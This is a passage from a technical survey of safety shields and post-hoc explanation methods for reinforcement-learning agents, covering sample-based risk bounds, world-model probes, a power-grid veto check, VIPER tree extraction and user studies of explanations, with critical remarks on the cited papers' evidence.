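Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield allows stays within the limit, and that every safe policy has an allowed counterpart with almost the same return. This is compatible with the proof by Heck and colleagues that no shield can both guarantee safety and leave safe policies alone, because that proof concerns shields that receive only the history and the current choice. In the coin-toss example, with a limit of 0.5, an agent that intends to press the button only after heads can assign a budget of 1 to heads and 0 to tails before the toss. The budgets average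 0.5, so the shield accepts them and blocks the button after tails.

The budgets make such a block easier to explain, because a log would show that the agent had assigned everything to heads. In the experiments, however, a heuristic helped choose the budgets, so the log might not reflect a preference the agent had learned.

The experiments covered media streaming, a grid world and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields built from observed frequencies alone often broke the limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields stayed within the limit but earned less reward until they had more data. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples produced no robust shield, because the intervals were too wide for any policy to meet the limit in the worst case. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes. Even if all 15 were safe, the violation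 rate could be as high as 18% (at 95% confidence), so the proof supports the method more strongly than these tests do.

A transition count of zero needs care, as with the Pac-Man ghosts that never turned back on the practice maps. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that no number of samples can rule out a transition without a further assumption. They assume either that the designers know which transitions exist or that every transition has at least some known minimum probability. Under the second assumption, enough data on the observed transitions can rule out any unseen ones.

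### Blocked, or not tried often enough

Suppose a robot has tried an action 50 times without an accident, and the shield's limit is 5%. If the true risk of an accident were $p$, the probability of $n$ safe attempts in a row would be $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After 50 safe attempts, the bound is about 5.8%, so a robust shield blocks the action. After 59, the bound is just under 5% and the shield allows it, although the action is exactly as dangerous as before. If one attempt had ended in an accident, the robot would have needed 93 attempts in total before the shield allowed the action.

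The number of attempts also depends on the method, and the table applies several methods to the same action. The shared interval corresponds to the approach of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, who divide the permitted 5% chance of error among all the transitions in the model, assumed here to number 1,000. Brorholt and colleagues also test intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that does not use the fact that the observed accident rate is zero.

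| Method | Estimate or upper bound after 50 safe attempts | Safe attempts needed to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided 95% bound | 5.8% | 59 |
| Two-sided 95% interval | 7.1% | 72 |
| Two-sided interval, shared among 1,000 transitions | 19.1% | 207 |
| Single estimate with weight 10 | 13.2% | 162 |
| Linearly updating interval, starting at 1 | 16.7% | 190 |
| Hoeffding interval, 95% | 19.2% | 738 |

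In one of Brorholt and colleagues' experiments, the agent had to walk around a predator. The agent with the single estimate almost never left its starting area, perhaps because the estimate starts at a high value.

A "blocked" message without a reason can therefore mean either that the action is too risky or that there is too little data to tell. Suppose the robot has tried another action 200 times and had 30 accidents. The lower bound on that action's risk is about 11%, which is above the limit. The action with 50 safe attempts has a lower bound of zero, so its true risk could be above or below the limit. Brorholt and colleagues observe that the shield does not distinguish the two cases. An explanation could distinguish them using numbers the program already has, such as "blocked because 50 safe attempts are too few to show a risk below 5%". An operator might then arrange supervised trials,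 which would be pointless for the action with 30 accidents.

A shield may also block an action because data is missing about a later step. If a robot has entered a corridor hundreds of times but rarely tried the turn at its end, the shield could block the entrance because of the turn, and a count of attempts at the entrance would be misleading. An optimistic shield has the opposite ambiguity, since "allowed" can mean that the agent has hardly tried the action.

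### Predicting in a compressed space

Counting works when the designers can list the states. If the agent's input is a camera image, almost every image is new, so there are few repeats to count. Designers then train neural networks to compress each observation into a set of numbers, the latent state, and to predict how the latent state changes with each action. Researchers call this learned dynamics model a world model.

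DreamerV3 is a widely used example. According to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), DreamerV3's latent state has a recurrent part, which carries information from step to step, and a random part made of discrete variables. The model predicts the next latent state from earlier ones and the agent's actions. Separate decoder networks turn a latent state into an image, a predicted reward and the probability that the episode continues. The policy trains on predicted sequences of latent states, without decoding them into images.

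To check a constraint with such a model, a program can encode the current observation, apply a candidate action, run the model forward many times and count the predicted futures that contain a violation. If 4 of 100 futures contain a crash, the estimated risk is 4%. According to Brorholt and colleagues, Goodall and Belardinelli estimated safety from simulated futures in a latent model in 2023.

Simulated attempts are much easier to run than real ones, but they measure risk in the model rather than in the world. If a robot performs an action safely in 59 simulated attempts, the risk under the model is probably below 5%, whereas 59 safe attempts in reality would be evidence about the actual risk. More simulations reduce the sampling error but not the error in the model. If the model's training data included no ice, for example, even a million safe simulations don't show that the action is safe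 on ice. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that shields on learned dynamics generally lack guarantees for a finite amount of data if they rely on sampling or latent representations.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use a latent state without simulating futures at run time. Their agent adapts to new tasks from the record of its recent episodes, with no change to its network. Each episode has a budget for costs such as collisions. Several critics estimate the future cost of an action from the latent state, and the shield uses the highest estimate $\hat Q$. If this exceeds the remaining budget $B$, the shield multiplies the action's weight by

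$$e^{-(\hat Q - B)}$$

and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With a remaining budget of 3 and an estimated cost of 5, the weight falls to about 14% of its original value.

Kwon and colleagues tested the shield on five tasks, with 100 test cases each. In a dark room where the agent cannot see the goal or obstacles, the average return rose from 0.62 to 0.90 and the average cost fell from 1.66 to 0.87. For a simulated four-legged robot, the return rose by 31% and the cost fell by 74%. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the cost fell by 81% but the return fell by 39%. They suggest that the shield was too cautious for HalfCheetah because the latent model's prediction error was larger on this task than on the other four.

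They also prove a bound on how fast the safety margin $b$, the remaining budget minus the estimated cost, can shrink in one step:

$$b_{t+1} \ge b_t - \Delta - L\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how inconsistent the critics' estimates are from one step to the next, $\varepsilon$ is the latent model's prediction error and $L$ is the critics' sensitivity to that error. If the current margin is 2, the inconsistency is 0.3 and the prediction term is 0.2, the next margin is at least 1.5. The bound does not certify the whole episode, because the shield can still choose an action with a negative margin.

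An operator could quickly read "estimated cost 5, remaining budget 3". As with the little-tried action, though, the estimate may be high because the action is costly or because the critics were trained on too little relevant data. The spread of the critics' estimates can help distinguish the two. Estimates of 4.8, 4.9 and 5 consistently indicate a costly action. If the estimates are 1, 2 and 5, the shield still uses 5, but much of that number probably reflects uncertainty. Displaying the range would require no extra computation, but it would not reveal a mistake that all the critics share.

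### What decoding shows

Decoding a predicted future into images is the most natural way to inspect a world model. For example, a passenger could watch what a car's model predicts will happen if the car holds its speed. Some models don't allow this because they do not reconstruct observations. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with two such variants. NE-Dreamer predicts the compressed form of the next observation, and R2-Dreamer matches the latent state to the compressed form of the current one.

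Researchers can train a decoder for such models afterwards. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) trains a small network to reconstruct the original pixels from fixed latent states. The pictures improve as the decoder trains, although the world model does not change. A poor picture may therefore mean that the decoder needs more training, and a good one may include details that come from the decoder's training images and not from the latent state. If every training image of a road has a kerb, the decoder can draw a kerb even when the latent state does not encode one.

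The contents of a latent state depend on how it is trained. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) points out that a latent state trained only to reconstruct images may keep irrelevant detail, while one trained to predict rewards better preserves what planning needs. Both kinds can miss safety hazards. A pedestrian covers few pixels, so blurring one adds little to the reconstruction error, and training to predict rewards does not encourage the latent state to represent a hazard that the reward ignores.

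A probe is an alternative to pictures. It is a small model trained to read one quantity from the latent state. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) probed two world models for the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each image into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates the next image by removing noise step by step. Zhang trained the probes on 10,000 frames per game and took the true positions from the game's memory. The table gives the best $R^2$ scores of linear probes in Breakout. A score of 1 is a perfect reading, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

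| Quantity | Raw image | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are not evidence about the world models, since the same kind of probe can read both from the raw image. The results for the ball are more informative. Both models make its position much easier to read than in the raw image, but an $R^2$ of 0.58 leaves a typical error of about 65% of the ball's usual vertical spread. If the ball were a hazard, a display based on this probe would often put it in the wrong place. In Pong, which has a simpler picture, the ball's position was readable with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95.

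A probe's success, like a decoder's, may reflect structure in the latent state or the probe's own capacity to fit the answer. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) calls this the attribution problem. Zhang's linear probes limit the problem because they have less capacity to fit the answer. More flexible probes raised the best result for the ball's horizontal position to 0.91 in both models.

A probe may be able to read a quantity from a model's internal state even if the model does not use that quantity to make predictions. To test this, Zhang shifted IRIS's internal state in the direction that the probe associates with each quantity. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96, and Zhang concludes that the model uses these quantities. The correlation is limited evidence for this, because a larger shift in almost any direction would probably change the predictions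 more, and Zhang does not report a comparison with random directions. The measurement also does not capture whether the predicted ball moved the right way. Zhang did not probe the policies trained with the models, so the results do not show why an agent chose a particular action.

It would also help to know when a model's predictions are unreliable. One measure available in DreamerV3 is surprise, the gap between the latent state it predicted and the one it infers after receiving the observation. *Reading the Room* (2026) sets up a test of whether a simple probe can read surprise from the recurrent state of a small DreamerV3. The test includes two groups of states with the same distribution of surprise but a roughly ninefold difference in reconstruction error. Low surprise therefore doesn't guarantee that the decoded image is accurate, so a display of predicted futures would need both surprise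 and reconstruction error.

### A one-step check on a power grid

Some designers have a detailed model but use it to answer a simplified question. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) does this for a simulated electricity network. A line's loading is the power it carries relative to its thermal limit, so a line with a loading above 1 is overheating. When one line fails, its power shifts to others, which can then fail too.

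A high-level neural network policy proposes either disconnecting one line or doing nothing. A fast simulation then computes what every line's loading would be at the next step. If any loading exceeds the limit, the shield replaces the proposed action with another. The lower level consists only of this check, so the hierarchy has no options in the sense used for the city simulator.

The reason for a veto, such as "disconnecting line 7 would load line 12 to 108% of its limit", is unusually easy to read. It contains a physical quantity, and an engineer can repeat the calculation. But the check covers only one step. In the car example, a one-step check would allow the car to hold its speed of three at six cells, where the full shield allows only braking. Malik acknowledges that overloads can also develop with a delay and proposes longer simulations as future work.

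Malik trained the policy on a small grid and tested it in 20 episodes, each with a forced line outage and up to 200 steps.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat policy | 50.4 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Flat policy with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

With the shield, the flat policy's peak loading still averaged 1.14, above the limit of 1. This contradicts Malik's description of safety as a hard rule that holds whatever the policy proposes. After an outage, every available action may leave some line overloaded, and a filter can then only choose among unsafe actions. The hierarchical controller stayed below the limit with almost no vetoes, so most of its safety in this test came from the policy's own proposals. The shield's readable reasons therefore explain very few of the controller's actions.

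All four controllers, including the flat policy without a shield, survived the full 200 steps on a larger grid that the policies had not trained on. Peak loading was 0.88 for the flat policy, 0.98 for the hierarchical policy alone and 0.87 for the hierarchical policy with the shield. These results do not support Malik's conclusion that flat policies are insufficient and that combining hierarchy with a shield is essential.

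The preprint also describes the shield inconsistently. In the main text, the limit on predicted loading is typically 1.0 and the shield replaces a vetoed action with the closest safe action, while in the appendix the limit is 0.98 and the shield replaces a vetoed action with doing nothing. An operator would need to know which version was running, because only the first would allow an action with a predicted loading of 0.99. The preprint still contains a note to replace its figures, which is another reason to treat the numbers as provisional.

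The check uses the simulator's own model of the grid, so the experiments do not show what happens when the model is wrong. Malik notes that a real grid would need a fast, reliable substitute and lists studies with human operators as future work.

### Carrying a certificate to the full system

An engineer who trains an agent on a simplified model needs to know how safe the agent will remain in the full system. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, answer this question for systems in which one part drives another but not the reverse. Their example is a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. Its tilt determines its sideways acceleration, but its position does not affect its tilt.

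The simplified model leaves out the dynamics of tilting and assumes that the aircraft takes any commanded tilt at once. The policy trains on this model, where its only inputs are position and velocity, and outputs a thrust and a desired tilt. In the full system, a conventional controller turns the aircraft towards the desired tilt, which takes time. If the policy's probability of failure in the simple model is at most $\delta$, the probability that the full system stays safe is at least

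$$1 - \delta - \frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,\big(e_0 + \beta D\big)$$

Here $e_0$ is the initial difference between the actual and the desired tilt, $\alpha$ is the share of this error that remains after each step, and $D$ is the total amount by which the policy changes its commands. The factor $\beta$ gives the error that each change adds, and $L$ describes how strongly an error in tilt affects the next position.

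For example, let $\delta = 0.025$, $L = 0.01$, $e_0 = 0$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 2$. If half of the error remains after each step, the guarantee is $1 - 0.025 - 0.02$, or 95.5%. With a slower controller that leaves 90% of the error, it falls to 87.5%. A reader can see how much of the permitted risk comes from the policy and how much from the simplification, and could then tune the controller or train the policy to a stricter limit. If $L$ were 1, the result would be negative and the certificate would guarantee nothing.

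The result depends on six assumptions. The first is that the aircraft's tilt affects its position but its position does not affect its tilt. This would fail if air currents near a wall tilted the aircraft. The other assumptions include that the two models agree on how the aircraft moves at a given tilt, that the tracking error shrinks over time, and that the policy's commands do not change too much in total.

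In the experiment, a simulated quadrotor flies to a goal on the edge of the permitted area. Rabiei and colleagues varied the controller's speed of response from 2 to 12 radians per second and its damping, which suppresses overshoot, from 0.2 to 1.0, and ran 100 flights for each setting. Failures occurred only when the response was at most 5 radians per second and the damping at most 0.6, where the tracking error was also largest. By the same calculation as for the robot, the 100 safe flights at each of the other settings are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%.

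These results support the general relationship between tracking and safety, but they do not test the numerical bound. Rabiei and colleagues do not report $L$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ or $D$ for the quadrotor. The bound also assumes that the next state is somewhat random, so that a small error in tilt changes the probabilities only slightly. The published equations for the quadrotor contain no noise, so two slightly different tilts lead to two different velocities with certainty, and no finite $L$ satisfies the assumption.

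The training limit also differs from the one in the proof. The proof limits the expected number of unsafe steps per episode to $\delta$, which also limits the probability of an unsafe episode to $\delta$. The training program divides the expected number of unsafe steps by the episode length before comparing it with 0.025. A policy that crossed the boundary for two steps in every 100-step flight would meet that limit, although every flight would be unsafe. The training therefore does not enforce a 2.5% limit on the chance of failure per flight, which a reader might infer from "$\delta = 0.025$".

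## Explaining a trained policy after the fact, and tests on people

A shield does not explain why the car brakes at eight cells, where it could also hold its speed. Researchers can explain such choices by copying the learned policy into a decision tree, answering questions from a causal model of the environment, or splitting the expected return into named parts. Splitting the return also changes how the agent trains, so it is only partly an explanation after the fact.

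### Copying a network into a tree

Saulières counts 34 works that train a readable substitute for an opaque policy, and half of them use decision trees. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced one such method, VIPER.

The obvious way to copy a network is to record the states it visits and its action in each, then fit a tree to these examples. But when the tree makes a mistake, it can reach states that the network never visited, and it has no examples of what to do there. VIPER therefore works in rounds:

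1. It runs the current policy and records the states it reaches. In the first round this policy is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. It labels each state with the action the network would take there and adds the result to the data from earlier rounds.
3. It draws a training set from all the data, favouring states in which a mistake is costly.
4. It fits a new tree to this set.

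At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that does best in cross-validation. To decide which states to favour in step 3, it gives each state the weight

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the network's expected return from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if it takes action $a$ once and then acts as usual. Suppose that far from the fallen tree, the car's best action has a value of −9 and its worst a value of −10. The weight is 1. Closer to the tree, the values might be −7 and −107, which gives a weight of 100. VIPER is then 100 times as likely to draw the second state, so the decision tree will probably get it right even if it has to get the first one wrong.

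Bastani and colleagues prove that judging two copies of a network by how often they choose the same action as the network can favour the worse copy. Their example amounts to a corridor in which the network walks left and turns off just before the end to collect a reward of, say, 30. A copy that always goes left agrees with the network at every step except the turn but earns nothing, while a copy that always goes right disagrees at almost every step but earns a reward at the other end that is less than one point below the network's.

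A better measure is the return lost through each disagreement, $V(s) - Q(s,\hat\pi(s))$, where $\hat\pi(s)$ is the copy's action. Bastani and colleagues show that the expected sum of this lost return over the states the copy visits equals the difference in return between the network and the copy. The measure therefore reflects performance only as the reward defines it. If the reward ignores a hazard, a mistake near it loses no return and gets no extra weight. Their formal guarantee that the copy will perform well also requires a kind of training loss that decision trees do not have, so for trees VIPER is a heuristic.

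In Atari Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes that won every point, as the network did. DAGGER, an older method that treats all mistakes as equally serious, needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. VIPER's tree took seven numbers as input, such as the ball's position and velocity, whereas the network took images. Equal scores do not show that the tree and the network made the same moves, let alone for the same reasons.

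A tree of 769 nodes is also hard to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot work through a deep tree in their heads, even though they can look up the rules behind a decision in a VIPER tree. Some of this size is avoidable. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) optimises the tree directly and reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

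### Answering "why not?" from a causal model

People often want to know why an agent did one thing and not another. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) answer such questions for an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent has four actions, including building supply depots and building barracks.

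The designers first draw a causal graph by hand. Each arrow connects two quantities and is associated with an action. For example, the numbers of supply depots and barracks both affect the number of allied units, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the player destroys. During training, a program uses the agent's recorded experience to fit an equation for each arrow.

Suppose the agent has just built a supply depot, and a user asks why it did not build barracks. The program constructs the answer as follows:

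1. It follows the arrows from the action the agent took: supply depots, allied units, destroyed units and buildings.
2. It follows the arrows from the action the user asked about: barracks, allied units, destroyed units and buildings.
3. It records the actual situation, with one supply depot and two barracks.
4. It uses the equations to estimate the situation in which building barracks would have been the right choice. This has three supply depots and is otherwise the same.
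5. It keeps only the difference, one depot against three, and adds the goal at the end of the chain.

The user reads that building a supply depot is more desirable, in order to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. This explanation omits the most useful part of the calculation. If the user also read that the agent would build barracks once it had three depots, they could watch to see whether it did.

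The graph describes how the game works, and the calculation takes only the chosen action from the policy. An agent that built depots because of a quirk in its training would get the same explanation as one that built them to win. Madumal and colleagues checked for this mismatch by using the equations to predict the agent's next action. With linear equations, the predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, 83.8% in a pole-balancing task and 56.9% for a simulated two-legged walker. The explanations are therefore much better supported in some environments than in others.

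### Splitting the return into named parts

A passenger who asks why the car braked may want to know whether it was saving time or avoiding a crash. An ordinary value $Q(s,a)$ combines the two. Reward decomposition keeps a separate value for each part of the reward, and the agent chooses the action with the highest total:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose the road is wet and the car is at eight cells with a speed of three. The values might be as follows.

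| Part of the reward | Brake | Hold | Brake minus hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −6 | −5 | −1 |
| Collision | −2 | −20 | +18 |
| Total | −8 | −25 | +17 |

The last column is the explanation. Braking loses a little time, but the car brakes because of the collision part of the total. The agent selects its action by comparing these totals, so the numbers describe that calculation, whereas a decision tree fitted afterwards may not.

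The parts must all use the same next action in their updates. Each one learns by the Q-learning update from its own part of the reward, but with $Q_c(s',a^{+})$ in place of the maximum, where $a^{+}$ is the next action with the highest total value. If each part used its own highest-valued action instead, the time part would be calculated as if the car sped on and the collision part as if it braked, so their sum would be the value of doing both at once.

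Even with this shared assumption, the parts depend on future behaviour that the reader cannot see. Rietz and colleagues (2023), whose work Saulières lists among hierarchical policies, illustrate the problem with an agent that must visit two targets, with an obstacle on the way to the left one. Midway between the targets, an agent without subgoals slightly preferred to move right, and the obstacle part of its values was small. The agent could have been heading for the right target, with the obstacle irrelevant, or it could have been about to turn left. When Rietz and colleagues edited the state to mark the right target as already visited, the obstacle part grew noticeably at the same position.

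They then trained a hierarchical agent. Its high-level policy chooses a point in the arena as a subgoal, and its low-level policy takes that point as an extra input and moves towards it. A display can show the subgoal next to the parts of the return. In one case, the obstacle lay between the agent and its subgoal, and the agent moved south because of the obstacle part. With a subgoal on the other side, the agent moved east from the same position because of the navigation part. The obstacle part for moving east was ten times as large in the first case, although the step would have taken the agent to the same place in both. The difference came from what the agent was likely to do afterwards, which the subgoal shows.

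The subgoal changes how a reader should interpret a number, which is a more specific benefit of hierarchy than having names for subtasks. But the display in the experiment could not show why the high-level policy had picked that subgoal, because that policy had a single undivided reward. The designers also chose the hierarchy and the reward parts by hand.

The values may be wrong. In the experiment, they kept changing drastically long after the agent was succeeding almost every time, so an explanation could change while the behaviour stayed the same. A small obstacle value is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the agent has learned to avoid the obstacle or that it has not yet learned that the obstacle is dangerous. Rietz and colleagues did not test the combination with people and call a user study the most important future work.

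### Can people predict the agent?

Madumal and colleagues did test their causal explanations. They recruited 120 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them into four equal groups. Participants watched five short clips of the StarCraft II agent. One group saw only the clips, while each of the others could also read one type of explanation: the causal answers described above, a more detailed causal version, or statements of which quantity an action was likely to increase. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one.

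| Explanation | Average score out of 16 | p-value against no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 0.006 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 0.097 |
| Relevant quantity | 8.97 | 0.930 |
| None | 8.53 | |

Participants predicted behaviour better with the simpler causal explanations than with no explanations or with relevant-quantity statements ($p = 0.034$ for the latter). The detailed version was not significantly better than either baseline. If "I don't know" scores zero, people with causal explanations got about 5.5 of the eight predictions right, and people without explanations got about 4.2. Participants did slightly worse on behaviour they had not seen explained, which is the kind of prediction an operator would most often need to make.

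Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, found a larger effect with pictures. Their agent uses DreamerV3, and they trained a second model on the same experience in reverse order. Given an action and its result, this reverse model generates an image of the situation that would have preceded them. If a user expected a different action, the image shows what the surroundings should have looked like for the agent to take it.

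In the study, 70 people watched videos of an agent failing to make coffee in a game after someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. Participants chose the cause from 16 combinations of an object and a change. All of them saw the video and four snapshots, and 37 also saw the generated images. Those who saw the images identified the cause 64.86% of the time, compared with 26.52% for the others.

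The result is useful for finding faults but is weaker evidence that people understood the policy. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained the agent in an unchanging world, so the generated images showed roughly where everything used to be. A participant could compare two pictures and spot the missing object without considering how the agent makes decisions. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that explanations that show an alternative situation often contain the answer to the test question. A stronger test would change the kitchen in a new way and ask participants what the agent would do, without showing them another image.

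*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a study in which participants guessed an agent's next action, read an explanation, marked any errors in it and guessed again. The odds of a correct guess were 4 to 18 times as high with the proposed method's explanations as in the comparison conditions, which included having no explanation. The study found no significant difference between the method's explanations and those written by human experts. This does not establish that the two are equally good, but it is encouraging because the method needs no expert when a question is asked.

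Predicting one action may not require knowing what the agent is trying to do. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), participants had to match an explanation to one of four goals in a maze game. When the explanations showed similar situations from a dataset, participants were right 53.0% of the time on average. They were right 69.3% of the time for an agent that pursued energy pills and ghosts, and 40.5% for one that ate dots. The paper suggests that people were reluctant to believe an agent was trying to lose its lives. If so, they are likely to miss the kind of faulty goal that an explanation should expose.

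A policy summary explains an agent's behaviour by showing people clips chosen to represent what it does. HIGHLIGHTS picks situations in which the choice of action makes a large difference to the return, a criterion similar to the one VIPER uses to weight states. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) compared such summaries with reward decomposition in two user studies. Decomposition was more useful for identifying an agent's priorities, but the summaries gave additional help when the agents' preferences differed only slightly.

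Users can also search for clips themselves. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants learned a query language for describing behaviour and matched queries with their meanings significantly more accurately than the 25% expected from guessing. Some had trouble with the syntax for constraints, which would limit the language's use for safety questions, since these are often about constraints.

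### Satisfaction and trust

People's sense that they understand an agent does not always match their ability to predict it. In the StarCraft II study, the causal explanations improved participants' predictions but did not get significantly higher ratings for helping them understand the agent. Participants did rate the causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-quantity statements. The explanations had no significant effect on any of the four measures of trust (confidence, predictability, reliability and safety). Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need more interaction, or that their agent was not a trustworthy player.

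*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) tested satisfaction more directly by giving some participants placebic explanations, which sound like reasons but contain nothing useful. These participants were not significantly less satisfied than those given actionable explanations, and they rated the explanatory power about the same. The paper concludes that quality is irrelevant to satisfaction as long as an explanation appears relevant. That conclusion is too strong, because failing to detect a difference does not prove there is none. The placebic explanations were also not significantly more satisfying than no explanation, so the ratings may have been insensitive to explanations of any kind. In either case, a high satisfaction score is poor evidence that an explanation is good.

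High scores are still easy to find. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants saw graphs of what caused several agents' behaviour. Graphs of particular situations received average ratings of 4.63 for helping participants understand, 4.50 for satisfaction and 4.75 for reliability, on what appears to be a five-point scale. The reported averages are all multiples of an eighth, as they would be with only eight participants. No comparison group saw an empty or misleading graph, so it is unclear how much the graphs' content affected the ratings.

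Users should trust an agent in situations it handles well and doubt it elsewhere, so more trust is not always better. Singh and colleagues write that their explanations increased satisfaction and trust and reduced mental effort. But their agent failed in every scenario, and a user who trusted it more after four failures might have drawn the wrong conclusion.

*ReShap* (2026) describes a "trust calibration task" in which participants watch paired clips of an original policy and an interpretable substitute and rate how much they trust each agent's decisions. Similar ratings would suggest that the two policies look alike. To measure calibration, the clips would also need to include mistakes, so that researchers could check whether trust fell when it should. The study's other task, in which participants read the interpretable policy and work out which action the agent would take, fits its purpose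 better.

### Tests of safety explanations and hierarchy

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing explanations of a shield on people. In its task, an agent steers towards a goal and avoids obstacles while an attacker sometimes forces it to take harmful actions. Two of the three methods used to protect the agent have a separate safety policy that acts as a post-shield, taking over when an action's estimated risk exceeds a threshold. The third, the safety-critic method of Srinivasan and colleagues, trains for the task and for safety together.

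Participants received one of three explanations. The first gave two numbers, an action's expected reward and expected risk. The second was a graph that grouped similar states and showed how the agent moved between groups. The third added the numbers to the graph and labelled each action a "task decision" or a "safety decision", depending on which policy usually made it.

Shefin and colleagues recruited 270 people, 30 for each combination of explanation and protected agent. Participants watched videos, then said what the agent would probably do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They also judged which of two agents was safer, one protected and one not. The last column of the table averages these judgments over the three protected agents.

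| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agent | Correct answers, protected agents | Chose the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| Graph | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| Combined | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that the combined explanation was the most effective. The table supports this only for protected agents, and only weakly. The main text gives no significance tests for these averages, and the 73.7% reported for the graph conflicts with the results for the three individual agents, which average 64.5%. People were slightly better at choosing the safer agent with the graph alone than with the combined explanation, and this task was the study's closest to a test of appropriate trust. When shown only the numbers, 12 of 30 people picked the safer agent in one comparison, fewer than the 15 expected by chance.

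The study shows that people can learn something about risk from these explanations, but participants were not asked which actions the shield would replace. A search found no studies that asked participants this, and Rieder and colleagues have left a user study of their shield trees to future work. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) has a suitable design. In a search-and-rescue game with four agents, participants saw a map with a failed task and an explanation of the conditions the agents had not met, then predicted what would happen on a second map. The conditions were task requirements, such as help from another agent, rather than safety conditions. To test a shield's explanations, the first map could show a blocked action, and participants could predict whether the shield would allow the same action on the second.

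The search also found no experiment that compared explanations from a hierarchical agent with those from a similar non-hierarchical agent, so the common claim that hierarchy helps people understand agents still lacks a direct test. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) came closest. In that study, a language model wrote either a single reward or separate rewards for the high and low levels. Participants watched videos of the resulting agents, six in a rescue task or four in a kitchen task, and rated how well the behaviour matched a written specification. These ratings measure whether hierarchical training makes an agent appear to do as people asked, but not whether people could explain or predict its behaviour.

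### When a convincing explanation is wrong

The main objection to explaining a policy afterwards is that the explanation can be plausible but false. A user who reads that the car braked to avoid hitting a tree cannot tell whether the network responded to the tree or to a shadow that usually appears near trees. Studies with people do not solve this problem, because participants who predict an agent well in ordinary situations may come to rely on an explanation that fails in unusual ones.

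Any user study of explanations should also measure their fidelity, as results from Shefin and colleagues show. Their graph predicted 63.4% of the agent's actions without an attack, 42.8% under attack, and between 32% and 34% for the protected agents. Yet participants who saw the combined explanation answered 77.4% of the questions about the protected agents correctly, perhaps because the questions were broad and the videos already showed much of the answer. The "safety decision" labels matter most for understanding a shield, but for one protected agent they identified the responsible policy only 59.2% of the time. The figure for another was 94.7%, but the task policy made most of that agent's decisions, so always answering "task" would also have scored well.

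Errors in the estimated risk ranged from 33% to 63%. The paper's introduction says they were below 33.5%, but this was true for only one of the five agents.

Another response is to verify the extracted tree. Bastani and colleagues did this for a toy version of Pong in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle. Each leaf of the tree always gives the same action, and the ball moves in a straight line between bounces, so linear inequalities can describe the whole system. A solver can then search for a starting position from which the paddle misses.

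The tree had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in tests, but the solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not fail in that situation. A verified fact about a copy can therefore be false of the original policy. Likewise, proving that the tree never loses would not show that the network never loses, and Bastani and colleagues say they cannot know whether the network has other failures.

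This difficulty disappears if the tree replaces the network, because the tree is then the policy and no longer has to be faithful to anything else. The tree is also easier to repair. Bastani and colleagues located the bad decision, added one question at the top of the tree and ran the solver again. The solver proved in less than five seconds that the repaired tree never loses, given the model of the game and a minimum vertical speed for the ball.

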